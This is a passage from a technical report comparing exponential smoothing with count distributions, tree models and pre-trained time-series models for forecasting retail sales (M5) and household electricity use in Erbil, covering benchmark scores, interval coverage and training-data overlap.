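| Quantile | 0.5% | 2.5% | 16.5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 83.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Normal | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

The normal quantiles have a 16 percent higher expected loss than the correct ones, although the normal distribution has exactly the right mean and variance. Raising the negative values to zero cuts the excess to 10 percent. Also rounding the other values to whole units increases it to 12 percent, mainly because the median becomes one unit instead of zero.

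Kolassa then scored six simple benchmarks suited to the data. Two take quantiles directly from a series' past sales, using either all days or only the same weekday. The other four fit a count distribution to the whole history, with zero-inflated versions adding an extra probability of selling nothing.

| Method | All levels | Total sales | One product in one store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical quantiles by weekday | 0.428 | 0.507 | 0.310 |
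| Historical quantiles, all days | 0.443 | 0.501 | 0.312 |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | 0.798 | 1.074 | 0.327 |
| Poisson | 0.813 | 1.074 | 0.360 |
| Zero-inflated negative binomial | 1.236 | 3.034 | 0.312 |
| Negative binomial, or a similar distribution where the variance is low | 1.872 | 3.034 | 0.349 |

The historical quantiles were clearly better on average than any of the fitted distributions, but the average mostly reflects levels for which nobody would choose a count distribution. The Poisson distribution is much too narrow at those levels. For a chain that sells 40,000 units a day, it implies a standard deviation of only 200 units, or half a percent. The negative binomial scored even worse, which Kolassa suspects was due to numerical problems in the fitting. At level 12, where count distributions are appropriate, the zero-inflated negative binomial was practically as good as the historical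 quantiles.

Kolassa was surprised that ARIMA, with its normal quantiles, appeared to do better than all six of his methods even at level 12. ARIMA also does better in the approximate scores above, as does ETS, whose loss of 0.300 is about 3 percent below that of the historical quantiles by weekday. He suggests that following changes in sales may matter more than using a proper count distribution. All six of his methods treat a sale from five years ago like one from last week, whereas ETS and ARIMA adapt to recent sales.

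The two sets of scores seem comparable. Like Kolassa's historical quantiles, the organisers' kernel density estimate appears to describe the whole history, and its scores are within 0.01 of theirs at every level.

### Smoothing with a count distribution

The sixth-placed entry combined the two advantages. It smoothed each product's sales after removing calendar effects and drew future sales from a negative binomial distribution. For example, if a product has a smoothed level of 0.5 units a day and Saturdays have a calendar factor of 1.4, the forecast mean for Saturday is 0.7 units. If the shop sells two units that day, the model divides two by 1.4 to get 1.43. With a smoothing parameter of 0.1, it then raises the level to 0.1 × 1.43 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.59.

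At level 12, this entry's loss of 0.264 was 12 percent below that of ETS and 15 percent below that of Kolassa's best method. It used no machine learning, and the team believes it needed far less computing than entries of similar rank. The team left out prices and stock shortages because it could not model them properly with the data available.

The lead over ETS cannot all be due to the negative binomial distribution, because the entry also used calendar factors that the benchmark lacked. The team considers such factors important, and notes in its paper that an earlier model with the same distribution and kind of smoothing did poorly in a test by Kolassa, who attributed this to the lack of outside factors.

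For single products, the entry's lead over ETS shrank as more stores were combined, from 12 percent in one store to 7 percent in one state and 2 percent across all ten stores. For whole departments in one store, the lead was 15 percent. The team's assumption that stores sell independently may have made the state and national distributions too narrow, which would explain the pattern, but the team did not test this.

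After the contest, Ziel fitted count distributions whose mean and spread depend on recent sales, averages across products and stores, and the weekday. With Poisson, negative binomial or generalised Poisson distributions, the loss at level 12 was about 8 percent below that of ARIMA. Using an information criterion to select one of seven distributions for each group of similar products increased the reduction to just over 10 percent, compared with about 12 percent for the best contest entries.

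Ziel's models used no prices, holidays or food assistance dates, so most of the possible gain at this level doesn't seem to depend on them. But the models were trained on many series together, whereas ETS is fitted to each series separately, so the gain can't all be attributed to the count distribution here either. The Poisson distribution did surprisingly well, given that nearly all the series vary more than it allows if the mean is constant. This may be because less variation is left to explain once the mean follows recent sales and the weekday. Ziel also worked with a test period whose results were already public, an advantage the contestants didn't have.

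Few contestants paid much attention to the zeros. According to the contest's forum, only one team, which finished seventh, used a zero-inflated distribution in its final entry. Many used a Poisson distribution or the Tweedie distribution, which allows for exact zeros and a long upper tail. In the usual software, a Tweedie model varies the mean but uses the same dispersion for all products, which Ziel considers unrealistic. Yet a blend of different models could do well. Nasios and Vogklis (2023), in *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting*, describe the methods of the team that finished third in the Uncertainty contest. They report that about 68 percent of the daily product-store sales were zero. For point forecasts, they blended Tweedie models with neural networks, some of which minimised squared error.

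### What a better forecast is worth to a shop

Shops rarely order single units. Kolassa gives the example of a product that sells three units in a week and comes in packs of eight. A forecast of four is more accurate than a forecast of six, but with either forecast the shop orders one pack if the shelf is empty and nothing if it still has six units.

Of 929 products at a European retailer, only 18 percent came in single units and 41 percent in cartons of twelve. Kolassa compared these pack sizes with the 97.5% quantiles that his six methods forecast for Walmart's unit sales. Depending on the method, 73 to 90 percent of the quantiles were six units or fewer. Two methods with significantly different losses may therefore lead to nearly the same stock.

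A better forecast can still change the timing of an order. If one method puts the 97.5% quantile at five units and another at six, a shop that orders whenever its stock is below the quantile acts differently only on days when it has exactly five units left. But Kolassa did not simulate any orders, and he combined pack sizes from one retailer with sales from another. His quantiles are also for single days, whereas a shop with two deliveries a week needs the distribution for several days. Over a longer period the quantiles are larger relative to a pack, so accuracy should matter more. Accuracy also matters more during promotions, when a shop may sell many packs.

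Makridakis and colleagues argued that small improvements in accuracy lead to considerable reductions in stock. Kolassa replies that the studies they cite concern other settings, such as aircraft spare parts and the monthly sales of a whole pharmaceutical company.

Newer evidence on spare parts shows that forecast accuracy and service can conflict. Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, fed forecasts from 38 methods into the same stock rule and replayed 20,330 real orders, counting an order as filled only if every item was in stock. More accurate methods tended to fill fewer orders (rank correlation −0.555). Methods that overestimated demand led to larger stocks, so fewer items were missing.

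This result is partly due to the design, because the stock rule used the same safety factor for every method. A planner with an accurate but low forecast could have filled more orders by raising the factor. Comparing the methods at equal stock cost would be a fairer test of the forecasts. The result also may not apply to shops, where customers can buy one item without the others. Chin and colleagues cite earlier work that found a weak positive link between accuracy and stock performance on M5 data.

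For sparse products, there may also be little left to predict. *When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested whether 12 pre-trained models could predict which of the next 64 days would have sales. On M5 products with at least 40 percent zeros, it compared the models with simple references such as the share of past sales on each weekday. On a scale from 0 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking of the days, the reference scored 0.043. The best model scored 0.013 higher, and the median model scored slightly lower.

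Part of the problem is that many of these models report the median as their point forecast. The median is zero whenever the chance of a sale is below 50 percent, so days with a 1 percent chance and a 49 percent chance get the same forecast. Averaging the forecast quantiles instead improved the ranking for most of those models, so their forecasts may contain information that a point score doesn't measure. But the best result on M5, which came from a simple classifier trained on a model's internal values, was only 0.033 above the reference. A weekly pattern, which ETS can track, seems to capture much of what is predictable about the timing of these sales.

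Combining models improves density forecasts a little further, at a high cost in computing. Zanotti (2026), in *The cost of ensembling*, compared single models and averages of two to five models on M5 product-store sales. The best single model was XGBoost, another program based on decision trees:

| Method | Scaled quantile loss | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost alone | 0.246 | 4.3 |
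| Average of four fast models | 0.242 | 15.2 |
| Average of the four most accurate models | 0.241 | 25.7 |

The best average reduced the loss by 2 percent and took six times as long. These losses cannot be compared with the contest scores because Zanotti used other quantiles, a seasonal naive divisor and equal weights for all series. The averages had no advantage in point forecasts, where XGBoost on its own had the lowest error.

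On a second dataset, with weekly sales from 46 online retailers, a single neural network had a lower quantile loss than any average (0.806 against 0.826 for the best). Zanotti chose the models for the "most accurate" averages by their results over the test period, which biases the comparison in favor of those averages. Retraining every two weeks instead of every week cut computing time on M5 by about a third and hardly affected accuracy. The study did not include exponential smoothing, so it does not show how much of the 4.3 hours a retailer could save by using ETS, or how much accuracy the retailer would lose.

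## Daily electricity use in 38 homes in Erbil

Neupane's benchmark includes exponential smoothing, which Zanotti's comparison and several of the electricity studies above left out. It compares AutoETS with tree models, neural networks and pre-trained models on the same daily meter readings from 38 homes in Erbil, and scores their quantile and point forecasts.

### The test

The record covers 1,861 days for each home, from May 2020 to June 2025, and Neupane kept the last 359 days for testing. On 48 consecutive Sundays, every method forecast each of the next 30 days for every home, for a total of 48 × 30 × 38 = 54,720 forecasts per method. The 30-day windows overlap, so these forecasts cover only 13,642 separate readings. The one-day-ahead results use even fewer readings, all from Mondays.

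The 24 configurations include two naive forecasts, four statistical models fitted to each home separately, tree models and neural networks trained on all the homes together, pre-trained models, and two averages of several methods. Some methods appear twice, once with weather data and once without. The figures below are for the versions without weather data unless otherwise noted.

AutoETS chose an error type, a trend and a weekly season for each home using an information criterion. Its first fit used 1,502 days. Neupane refitted it every four weeks and, in between, only updated its level and seasonal corrections with the new readings. The predictive distribution is normal, with the variance the model implies at each horizon. Neupane raised negative quantiles to zero for every method.

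The software probably considered fewer models for homes with even one zero reading. According to Nixtla's *AutoETS Model*, which documents the software, it considers only the six fully additive models if a series contains a zero. One day without power can therefore rule out multiplicative errors for a home, and without them its forecast intervals can't widen in winter and narrow in summer.

### Scores at three horizons

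The table gives results for the first seven days of each forecast. The scaled CRPS for a home is its CRPS divided by that home's seasonal naive error before the test period.

| Method | Scaled CRPS | Mean absolute error (kWh) | Coverage of 80% intervals | Average width (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (pre-trained) | 0.528 | 5.53 | 78% | 16.7 |
| TimesFM-2.5 (pre-trained) | 0.529 | 5.52 | 81% | 17.6 |
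| Average of seven methods | 0.531 | 5.53 | 81% | 17.8 |
| AutoETS | 0.543 | 5.60 | 82% | 18.9 |
| N-HiTS (best neural network trained on these homes) | 0.545 | 5.66 | 82% | 19.2 |
| ARIMA, chosen automatically | 0.546 | 5.60 | 82% | 18.7 |
| XGBoost (trees) | 0.564 | 5.65 | 74% | 16.7 |
| LightGBM (trees) | 0.573 | 5.74 | 73% | 16.7 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.696 | 7.05 | 86% | 25.7 |

AutoETS improves on the seasonal naive forecast by 0.153, which is 91 percent of the 0.168 improvement from Chronos-2. Chronos-2's score is 3 percent lower than that of AutoETS. In the original units, that difference is roughly 0.1 kWh a day, for homes that typically use about 20 kWh.

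The next table repeats the comparison at all three horizons, with each method's CRPS as a fraction of the seasonal naive forecast's:

| | One day | One week | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.722 | 0.759 | 0.749 |
| AutoETS | 0.751 | 0.780 | 0.772 |
| N-HiTS | 0.752 | 0.783 | 0.773 |
| XGBoost | 0.779 | 0.811 | 0.776 |
| AutoETS's share of Chronos-2's improvement | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| Chronos-2's skill over AutoETS | 4% | 3% | 3% |

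At 30 days, an average of eight methods, six of them with weather inputs, did better than Chronos-2, reaching 0.739. Measured against that average, AutoETS's share is 87 percent, and it trails by 4 percent.

The seasonal naive forecast is a weak reference at 30 days, because the standard formula makes its intervals more than twice as wide in the fifth week as in the first. Every other method therefore looks better against it. From one week to 30 days, AutoETS's lead over the seasonal naive forecast shrinks from 21 to 18 percent on point error but grows slightly on the CRPS. The share of Chronos-2's improvement that AutoETS achieves hardly depends on these wide intervals, and is still 93 percent on point error at 30 days.

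The seasonal naive forecast is a sounder reference at one week, where its intervals are only somewhat too wide. If it had the same ratio of CRPS to point error as AutoETS, its score would be 0.684 instead of 0.696, and the share would fall from 91 to 90 percent. A plain average of the last week or month would have been a more useful addition, because it would have shown how much of AutoETS's gain requires a fitted model.

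### Results home by home

AutoETS beat the seasonal naive forecast in all 38 homes. The table shows how often its rivals had a lower CRPS than AutoETS at one week:

| Rival | Homes where it beat AutoETS |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 84% (32 of 38) |
| Average of seven methods | 84% (32 of 38) |
| N-HiTS | 42% (16 of 38) |
| XGBoost | 11% (4 of 38) |
| LightGBM | 11% (4 of 38) |

Chronos-2's lead is therefore small but consistent across homes. If Chronos-2 and AutoETS were equally good and the homes were independent, a split at least as lopsided as 32 to 6 would occur about once in 40,000 times. The homes share the same weather, however, so they are not independent and the evidence is weaker. The 16 to 22 split for N-HiTS could easily have arisen by chance, and its performance relative to AutoETS was unrelated to how volatile a home's use was.

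Neupane's formal tests mostly agree. The Friedman test rejects the hypothesis that all the methods have the same average rank at every horizon. At one week, the conservative Nemenyi test finds a significant difference between AutoETS (average rank 8.05) and XGBoost (14.63), but not between AutoETS and Chronos-2 (3.74).

The more sensitive Wilcoxon tests compare only the best-ranked method with each of the others. One day ahead, Chronos-2 was significantly better than all 23 alternatives. At one week, the average of seven methods ranked first. It was significantly better than AutoETS but tied with Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-Bolt, an older relative of Chronos-2. Neupane did not report a direct Wilcoxon test of Chronos-2 against AutoETS at that horizon, but the 32 to 6 split leaves little doubt about the result for these homes. Data from 38 homes in one city can't show whether it would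 hold in another.

The networks and tree models learned from all 38 homes at once but did not outperform a separate small model for each home. Neupane attributes the networks' results to the amount of data, about 1,320 training days per home, and to the large share of noise in a single household's use. The pre-trained models learned from a far larger and more varied collection of series. They are unlikely to have trained on data from these homes, which Jaf (2026) published only in April 2026 in *Erbil Smart Home Energy Dataset*.

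### Interval width and coverage

Chronos-2 has a 3 percent lower CRPS than AutoETS but only a 1 percent lower absolute error, so more than half of its lead on the CRPS seems to come from the spread and shape of its distributions. Its 80% intervals are 12 percent narrower and cover 78% of the observed values, compared with 82% for AutoETS.

For AutoETS, the excess is all at the lower end. Of the outcomes, 90.0 percent fell at or below its 90% quantile, but only 8.4 percent fell at or below its 10% quantile. A normal curve tends to produce this error on right-skewed data, as in the earlier example with a mean of 5 kWh.

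The intervals may also have been too wide because consumption varied less in the test year. The average change from one week to the next was 14 percent smaller in the test period than before it. A normal 80% interval based on the earlier spread would then be 16 percent too wide and cover about 86 percent of outcomes, as the seasonal naive intervals did. Using less history might not help AutoETS much. The ARIMA models used only the last 730 days, and their intervals were almost as wide, with the same coverage.

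By contrast, XGBoost's absolute error is within 1 percent of AutoETS's, but its CRPS is 4 percent worse. If its ratio of CRPS to absolute error had matched AutoETS's, its CRPS would have been 0.547 instead of 0.564, closing about four fifths of the gap between the two models.

The likely cause is the way Neupane built the tree models' intervals. He used conformal prediction with eight past 30-day windows, so each home had only eight absolute errors for each day ahead, and he took their 80% quantile as the interval's half-width. If conditions stay the same, a new absolute error is equally likely to fall in any of the nine ranges separated by those eight. It has a 6/9 (67%) chance of being smaller than the sixth-smallest error and a 7/9 (78%) chance of being smaller than the seventh. The usual formula places the 80% quantile between those two errors, which implies coverage of about 73%. The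 tree models' actual coverage was 73% to 74%.

*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives a standard correction, which sets the half-width of an 80% interval to the error whose rank is 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up. With eight errors, the rank is 7.2, rounded up to 8, so the half-width is the largest error. The intervals, which were too narrow, would then be too wide, covering about 89 percent on average.

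More back-test windows would be a better remedy, because widths based on eight errors are also erratic. A formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) implies that, with a target of 80 percent, the true coverage for a particular home and day ahead has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points with eight errors, compared with 4 points with 99 errors. Some of XGBoost's intervals are far too narrow and others are wider than necessary, which helps to explain why they cover less than Chronos-2's although both have an average width of 16.7 kWh. The windows also span only 240 days, so the widths for early December come mainly from spring, summer and autumn, when errors are smaller.

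The tree models' poor density scores are thus weak evidence against tree models. They mostly reflect a method of building intervals that Neupane could have replaced without changing the point forecasts. AutoETS needed no separate method for building intervals, because its variance formula uses all the residuals in the record.

These results provide little evidence about extremes, since the highest quantile in the study is 90%. AutoETS was accurate at that quantile, but its normal distribution probably puts the 99% quantile too low, so a network operator worried about overloaded transformers can't rely on the 91 percent share.

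### Why a drifting level suits exponential smoothing

In two of the three homes for which Neupane plots autocorrelations, daily use has a correlation of about 0.5 between days up to two weeks apart, and still roughly 0.25 between days 60 apart. This is because about half of the variance is daily noise that doesn't carry over, and the other half comes from a level that takes months to change. SES was designed for series like this, with noise around a slowly moving level. The third home, which uses the least electricity, has correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3, so no method can forecast its use well from its past.

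A simplified home shows how large the gains can be. Suppose its use is a constant level plus independent daily noise with standard deviation s:

| Forecast | Standard deviation of its error | Reduction from seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.41s | – |
| SES with a = 0.2 | 1.05s | 25% |
| The true level | s | 29% |

The seasonal naive forecast contains the noise of one past day and the outcome has its own noise, so the error variance is 2s². SES averages over many past days, so its forecast contains little of their noise. Knowing the true level would reduce the SES error by only 5 percent. In Erbil, AutoETS reduced the one-day point error by 24 percent and Chronos-2 by 25 percent. These results match the example partly by luck, because real levels change, but the example explains why so many different methods have similar errors.

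SES is a moving average with declining weights, and the tree models learned the same structure without having it built in. In the weather version of LightGBM, the average of the last seven days accounted for 75 percent of the total improvement in fit from the model's splits, and all the moving averages together accounted for 83 percent.

Calendar patterns add little at short horizons. The weekly cycle is weak, so a method loses little by estimating it slightly wrong. The yearly cycle is much stronger but slow. From July to January, use rises by about half of its yearly average, or roughly 8 percent of that average per month. The change over a week is small compared with the daily noise, and the smoothed level tracks it.

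Over 30 days the drift starts to matter, and AutoETS has no yearly component. This may be why the tree models, which use the month and the day of the year as inputs, had a 2 percent lower point error than AutoETS at that horizon. Their CRPS was still slightly worse because their intervals were narrow.

### Sudden cold and a changing power supply

Exponential smoothing is suited to slow changes, but the heating season started abruptly, and every method missed the jump in electricity use. For the average of seven methods, the scaled point error rose from 0.49 in the week after 24 November 2024 to 1.17 in the week after 1 December.

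Methods that use only past consumption could hardly have predicted the jump, because earlier readings held no sign of it. After a jump, a smoothing method adjusts at a rate set by its parameter. With a = 0.2, the level covers 79 percent of a lasting jump within seven days, so the next Sunday's forecast would already be much better. A brief cold spell causes larger errors in the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats all of the extra consumption the following week. Its worst week began on 2 March 2025, when use fell after a cold spell.

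It is unclear whether a weather forecast would have improved the consumption forecasts. Kurdistan24's *Arctic air mass to hit Iraq next week* (2024) reports that on 21 November Iraq's weather authority predicted that a front would reach the Kurdistan Region on 25 November and lower temperatures by 8 to 10 °C. But the consumption forecasts were still accurate in the week the front was due, and the jump in error came a week later. Households may have waited before switching on their heaters, or something other than temperature may have changed. The smaller error peak after 23 February fits the weather better, since The New Region's *Baghdad records lowest temperature in 13 years* (2025) describes a cold wave across Iraq in the same week.

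The electricity supply is another possible cause. 964media's *Kurdistan's Ministry of Electricity* reports that the regional grid supplied an average of 12 hours and 44 minutes of power a day in 2024. Homes had 19 to 20 hours in spring and autumn, but often only 6 or 7 at the height of summer and winter. When the grid is off, many households buy electricity from neighbourhood generators, which the ministry's meters may not record. The readings therefore depend on how long the grid was on as well as on how much electricity people wanted to use.

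The supply also changed during the test year. Kurdistan24's *KRG Expands Runaki Project to Provide 24-Hour Electricity in Erbil* reports that a programme for round-the-clock power launched in October 2024, and Rudaw reports that eight more Erbil neighbourhoods joined in February 2025. A home that switched from a generator to the grid would show a sudden and lasting rise in metered use. Nobody has reported whether any of the 38 homes made this switch. None of the methods used hours of supply as an input, although in a city with rationed power this could be more useful than temperature.

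The four months from December to March contribute roughly two fifths of the total error. The scaled point error of the seven-method average was 0.79 to 0.91 in those months, compared with 0.41 in August. The test covers only one year, so this share comes from a single winter with two cold waves and an expanding grid. Another winter could change the gaps between methods, particularly a gap as small as 3 percent.

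### Weather records that repeat

Seven of the configurations had versions with and without weather data. At one week, the version with weather data was worse in every case. The scaled point error rose by less than 1 percent for LightGBM and by 2 percent for Chronos-2, but by 11 percent for N-HiTS.

Neupane's check of the weather record suggests that some of it was copied, which is a better explanation than weather not mattering. The average temperatures have eight or more decimal places, so two days should almost never share a value. Yet on 68 percent of dates, at least one temperature value also appears on two or more other dates. These dates form three blocks of about a year each, beginning in May 2020, May 2022 and May 2024. The simplest explanation is that somebody filled three gaps with the same year of weather. However, Jaf describes the weather data as coming from sensors near the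 houses, and Neupane had not been able to confirm the copying with the data's owners.

The last block covers nearly the whole test period, so the models with weather inputs were probably given temperatures from another year. This would most harm the networks that relied most on those temperatures. Neupane tried to compare results separately for sound and suspect dates, but only one date in the one-week windows passed the check. The value of weather inputs for these homes therefore remains unknown. The comparison between AutoETS and the plain version of Chronos-2 is unaffected, because neither used the weather record.

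Correct temperatures could still improve the forecasts, especially in the cold months, when metered use in Erbil is highest and the errors are largest. The 91 percent share applies only to what a forecaster can get from past consumption.

### Running times

The table gives the total time for all 48 forecast dates and 38 homes, on a machine with one graphics processor:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
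| Chronos-2 | 8.5 seconds |
| N-HiTS, three training runs | 1.3 minutes |
| XGBoost or LightGBM, without tuning | under 2 minutes |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.3 minutes |
| AutoETS | 4.6 minutes |
| ARIMA, chosen automatically | 17 minutes |
| Average of seven methods | 21 minutes |

Chronos-2, the most accurate single model, was also about 32 times faster than AutoETS, even though speed is a standard argument for exponential smoothing. Chronos-2 needs no fitting, whereas AutoETS estimates and compares several models for every home at each refit. The difference does not matter for 38 homes. If the times grew in proportion to the number of homes, a year of weekly forecasts for a million homes would take this machine about 84 days with AutoETS and less than three with Chronos-2. A utility using AutoETS could spread the fits over many ordinary processors or refit less often, and it would not need a graphics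 processor.

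## Pre-trained models against exponential smoothing in public benchmarks and simulations

On the 38 homes in Erbil, the pre-trained model Chronos-2 beat AutoETS by about 3 percent on the CRPS. Public benchmarks cover far more series, and in some of them pre-trained models lead AutoETS by 40 or 50 percent. Part of that larger gap probably comes from how the organisers ran exponential smoothing.

### How a pre-trained model produces quantiles

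A pre-trained model is a neural network that forecasts a new series from that series' past values alone, without changing its parameters. During training, a program typically cuts many series at some point, gives the network the values before the cut, and adjusts the parameters to lower the pinball loss on the values after it.

Ebrahim and colleagues describe how TimesFM-3, a network with 330 million parameters that Google released in August 2026, produces a forecast. The program first rescales the series, so that a shop's sales of 5 units a day and a grid's load of 5,000 MW end up on a similar scale. It then cuts the series into patches of 32 consecutive values, which makes 12 patches for a year of daily readings, and encodes each patch as a vector. The network's 20 layers relate the patches to one another. For each future period, the network returns nine quantiles, from 10 to 90 percent.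 The program converts these back to the original units and uses the median as the point forecast.

The original Chronos, from 2024, converts each value to one of a fixed set of levels and draws possible futures one step at a time, much as an ETS model simulates paths. With 20 draws per series, a common setting, the 10% quantile depends on the lowest two or three draws.

Neither network has an explicit model of the errors. ETS intervals widen with the horizon at a rate set by the smoothing parameter, while how much a network's intervals widen depends on similar patterns in its training data. The networks' quantiles can also be in the wrong order. On simulated intermittent series, TimesFM-3's quantiles crossed in 32 to 46 percent of forecast steps, and the researchers had to sort them.

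### AutoETS in GIFT-Eval

*GIFT-EVAL* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 model versions on 97 forecasting tasks from 23 datasets. It approximated the CRPS from nine quantiles and divided it by the seasonal naive forecast's score, so 1.00 matches that forecast and lower scores are better. Averaged over all tasks, the largest version of the pre-trained model Moirai scored 0.593 and AutoETS scored 1.42 × 10²³.

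A single task accounts for AutoETS's enormous average. On hourly electricity use by 370 clients, forecast 30 days ahead, AutoETS scored 1.38 × 10²⁵. Dividing that score by all 97 tasks gives the overall average, and dividing it by the 32 energy tasks gives the energy average of 4.31 × 10²³. The score adds up the losses of all the clients before dividing, so an explosive forecast for one client would be enough to make it this large.

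The individual tasks are more informative. These are some of those that involve consumption:

| Task | AutoETS | Best pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, hourly, next 48 hours | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Electricity, daily, next 30 days | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Electricity, weekly, next 8 weeks | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Hierarchical sales, daily, next 30 days | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Hierarchical sales, weekly, next 8 weeks | 0.62 | 0.33 |
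| Car parts, monthly, next 12 months | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Only eight of the 32 energy tasks use the electricity clients, and the others concern solar output and transformer temperature. The sales average for AutoETS, 30.8, is as misleading as its energy average. It covers four tasks. AutoETS scored below 1 on the three in the table, so its score on the fourth task, forecasting restaurant visitors, must be about 121.

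AutoETS did poorly on electricity even where its forecasts did not explode. One reason is that Aksu and colleagues gave the statistical methods at most the last 1,000 values of each series. That covers six weeks of hourly readings but only ten days of quarter-hourly ones, less than two weekly cycles. For Moirai, they searched for the best input length between 1,000 and 8,000 values. They also stopped any statistical method that needed more than a day for a dataset and entered the seasonal naive score in its place. AutoETS scores exactly 1.00 on three of the eight electricity tasks, so those scores are probably seasonal naive substitutes and not results for exponential smoothing.

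The daily tasks had a further problem. The seasonal naive forecast has the same average percentage error on them as the plain naive forecast, as it would if the program had set the cycle length to one day. AutoETS probably ran with the same setting and so could not track a weekly cycle in sales. The seasonal naive forecast was also a weak reference, so even modest methods look good against it. Its point forecasts on the daily tasks were apparently identical to the plain naive forecast's, yet the plain naive forecast's CRPS was 20 percent lower.

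AutoETS came much closer on data with longer intervals between values, where series are usually short and have at most one yearly cycle:

| Frequency | AutoETS | Best pre-trained model | AutoETS's share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.772 | 0.738 | 87% |
| Quarterly | 0.798 | 0.788 | 95% |
| Yearly | 0.804 | 0.775 | 87% |

One would expect this pattern if the settings caused much of the gap on hourly and daily data. It doesn't prove that they did, because meter readings may also contain more structure that ETS cannot represent, such as a second cycle. Double seasonal smoothing (HWT) would help separate the two explanations, but it was not among the methods.

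The pre-trained models in these tables date from 2024, and newer ones have overtaken them. At that time, a network trained separately on each dataset had the best average CRPS, 0.563. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading pre-trained models now rank ahead of such networks on GIFT-Eval. TimesFM-3 ranked first among pre-trained models on three public benchmarks when it came out.

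A second general benchmark, fev-bench, also includes AutoETS and the seasonal naive forecast. Its energy data are closer to this report's subject because they include national and household load, along with electricity prices and wind and solar output.

### Energy benchmarks without exponential smoothing

General benchmarks treat energy as one category among many. Obermeier and colleagues therefore collected 54 energy datasets in nine categories, such as load, generation and market prices, and compared pre-trained models with tree models that they tuned for each dataset. The scores are medians of the root mean squared error, normalised so that datasets in different units are comparable:

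| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2, with inputs such as weather | 0.472 |
| TiRex-2, with the same kind of inputs | 0.474 |
| XGBoost | 0.611 |
| Random forest | 0.696 |

Chronos-2's error is 23 percent lower than XGBoost's, but this doesn't show how far Chronos-2 is ahead of exponential smoothing, because the gap between tree models and exponential smoothing varies widely. In Erbil, XGBoost's point error was within 1 percent of AutoETS's, while in the M5 Accuracy contest the winning tree models had a 22 percent lower error than ETS. Chronos-2 also had outside information, such as weather, that plain ETS cannot use.

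The squared error also does not test the density forecasts. More than half of Chronos-2's small lead in Erbil came from the spread and shape of its distributions, so a point score could understate a pre-trained model's advantage.

Other energy benchmarks have similar gaps. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared pre-trained models with a seven-day average on British and Swiss grid data, and Genov and colleagues dropped ETS from their live test within weeks. Obermeier and colleagues describe a study of household load in which pre-trained models matched networks trained from scratch, particularly when the pre-trained models were given a longer history. The study used only past consumption, so exponential smoothing would have been a natural reference.

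### Test data in the training data

A pre-trained model may have seen the test data during training. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Meyer and colleagues, which covered 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pre-trained models. Only about 6 percent of them had never appeared in any model's training data. Even an overlap of 0.1 percent could change the mean percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

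A pre-trained model may score well on a benchmark because it was trained on the same data, whereas exponential smoothing learns only from the past of the series it forecasts. This problem is serious for consumption data because there are few large public collections. GIFT-Eval comes with a training collection that excludes its test data but includes all 30,490 product-and-store series from M5 and 5,520 smart meters from London. TimesFM-3 was trained on this collection, among others, so a good score on M5 would be weak evidence that it can forecast another retailer's sales.

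Aksu and colleagues measured the effect by training new versions of Moirai without the test data and comparing them with the originals. The originals did better on most of the affected datasets, and their advantage grew with the forecast horizon. The Moirai scores above come from the new versions, but the training data of Chronos and TimesFM partly overlap with the test data. Overlap cannot explain the whole lead over AutoETS, because one of the new Moirai versions scored 0.48 on daily electricity use, against 0.91 for AutoETS.

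Pre-trained models have a legitimate advantage in learning from similar series, and the same collection contains almost 1.8 million series of energy use in buildings. A utility benefits if a model has learned how buildings generally behave, but not if it has memorised last year's readings from the test homes.

### A simulation with nine known processes

Simulated series avoid the problem of memorised data because they don't exist until the researcher generates them. Ebrahim and colleagues defined nine processes and generated 200 series from each process at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 values), 7,200 in all. Every method forecast the next 12 values. The researchers gave the classical methods the true length of the seasonal cycle, which was 12 where there was one, but gave TimesFM-3 only the values.

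The scores below are for 80% intervals. Each is ten times the sum of the pinball losses at the 10% and 90% quantiles, averaged over the four lengths and scaled by the naive or seasonal naive error on the past data.

| Process | Score: AutoETS | Score: AutoARIMA | Score: TimesFM-3 | Coverage: AutoETS | Coverage: TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation around a fixed mean | 7.67 | 6.36 | 6.05 | 85% | 82% |
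| The same, with correlated shocks | 9.09 | 6.98 | 6.86 | 87% | 82% |
| Persistent drift | 22.12 | 22.03 | 21.24 | 62% | 70% |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 11.04 | 5.65 | 5.69 | 66% | 85% |
| ETS with trend and season | 6.51 | 4.29 | 3.98 | 69% | 82% |
| Level with a sudden break | 7.21 | 7.53 | 4.55 | 99% | 86% |
| Growth that levels off | 5.91 | 5.17 | 4.55 | 77% | 85% |
| Intermittent demand | 4.50 | 4.40 | 3.54 | 84% | 82% |
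| Fluctuation with bursts of volatility | 7.07 | 5.82 | 5.67 | 83% | 81% |

TimesFM-3 beat AutoETS on all nine processes, by 4 to 48 percent. Its coverage, averaged over the processes, stayed between 80 and 83 percent at every length, but coverage for a single process and length ranged from 58 to 92 percent. Its coverage typically differed from 80 percent by 4.7 points, compared with 10.1 points for AutoETS.

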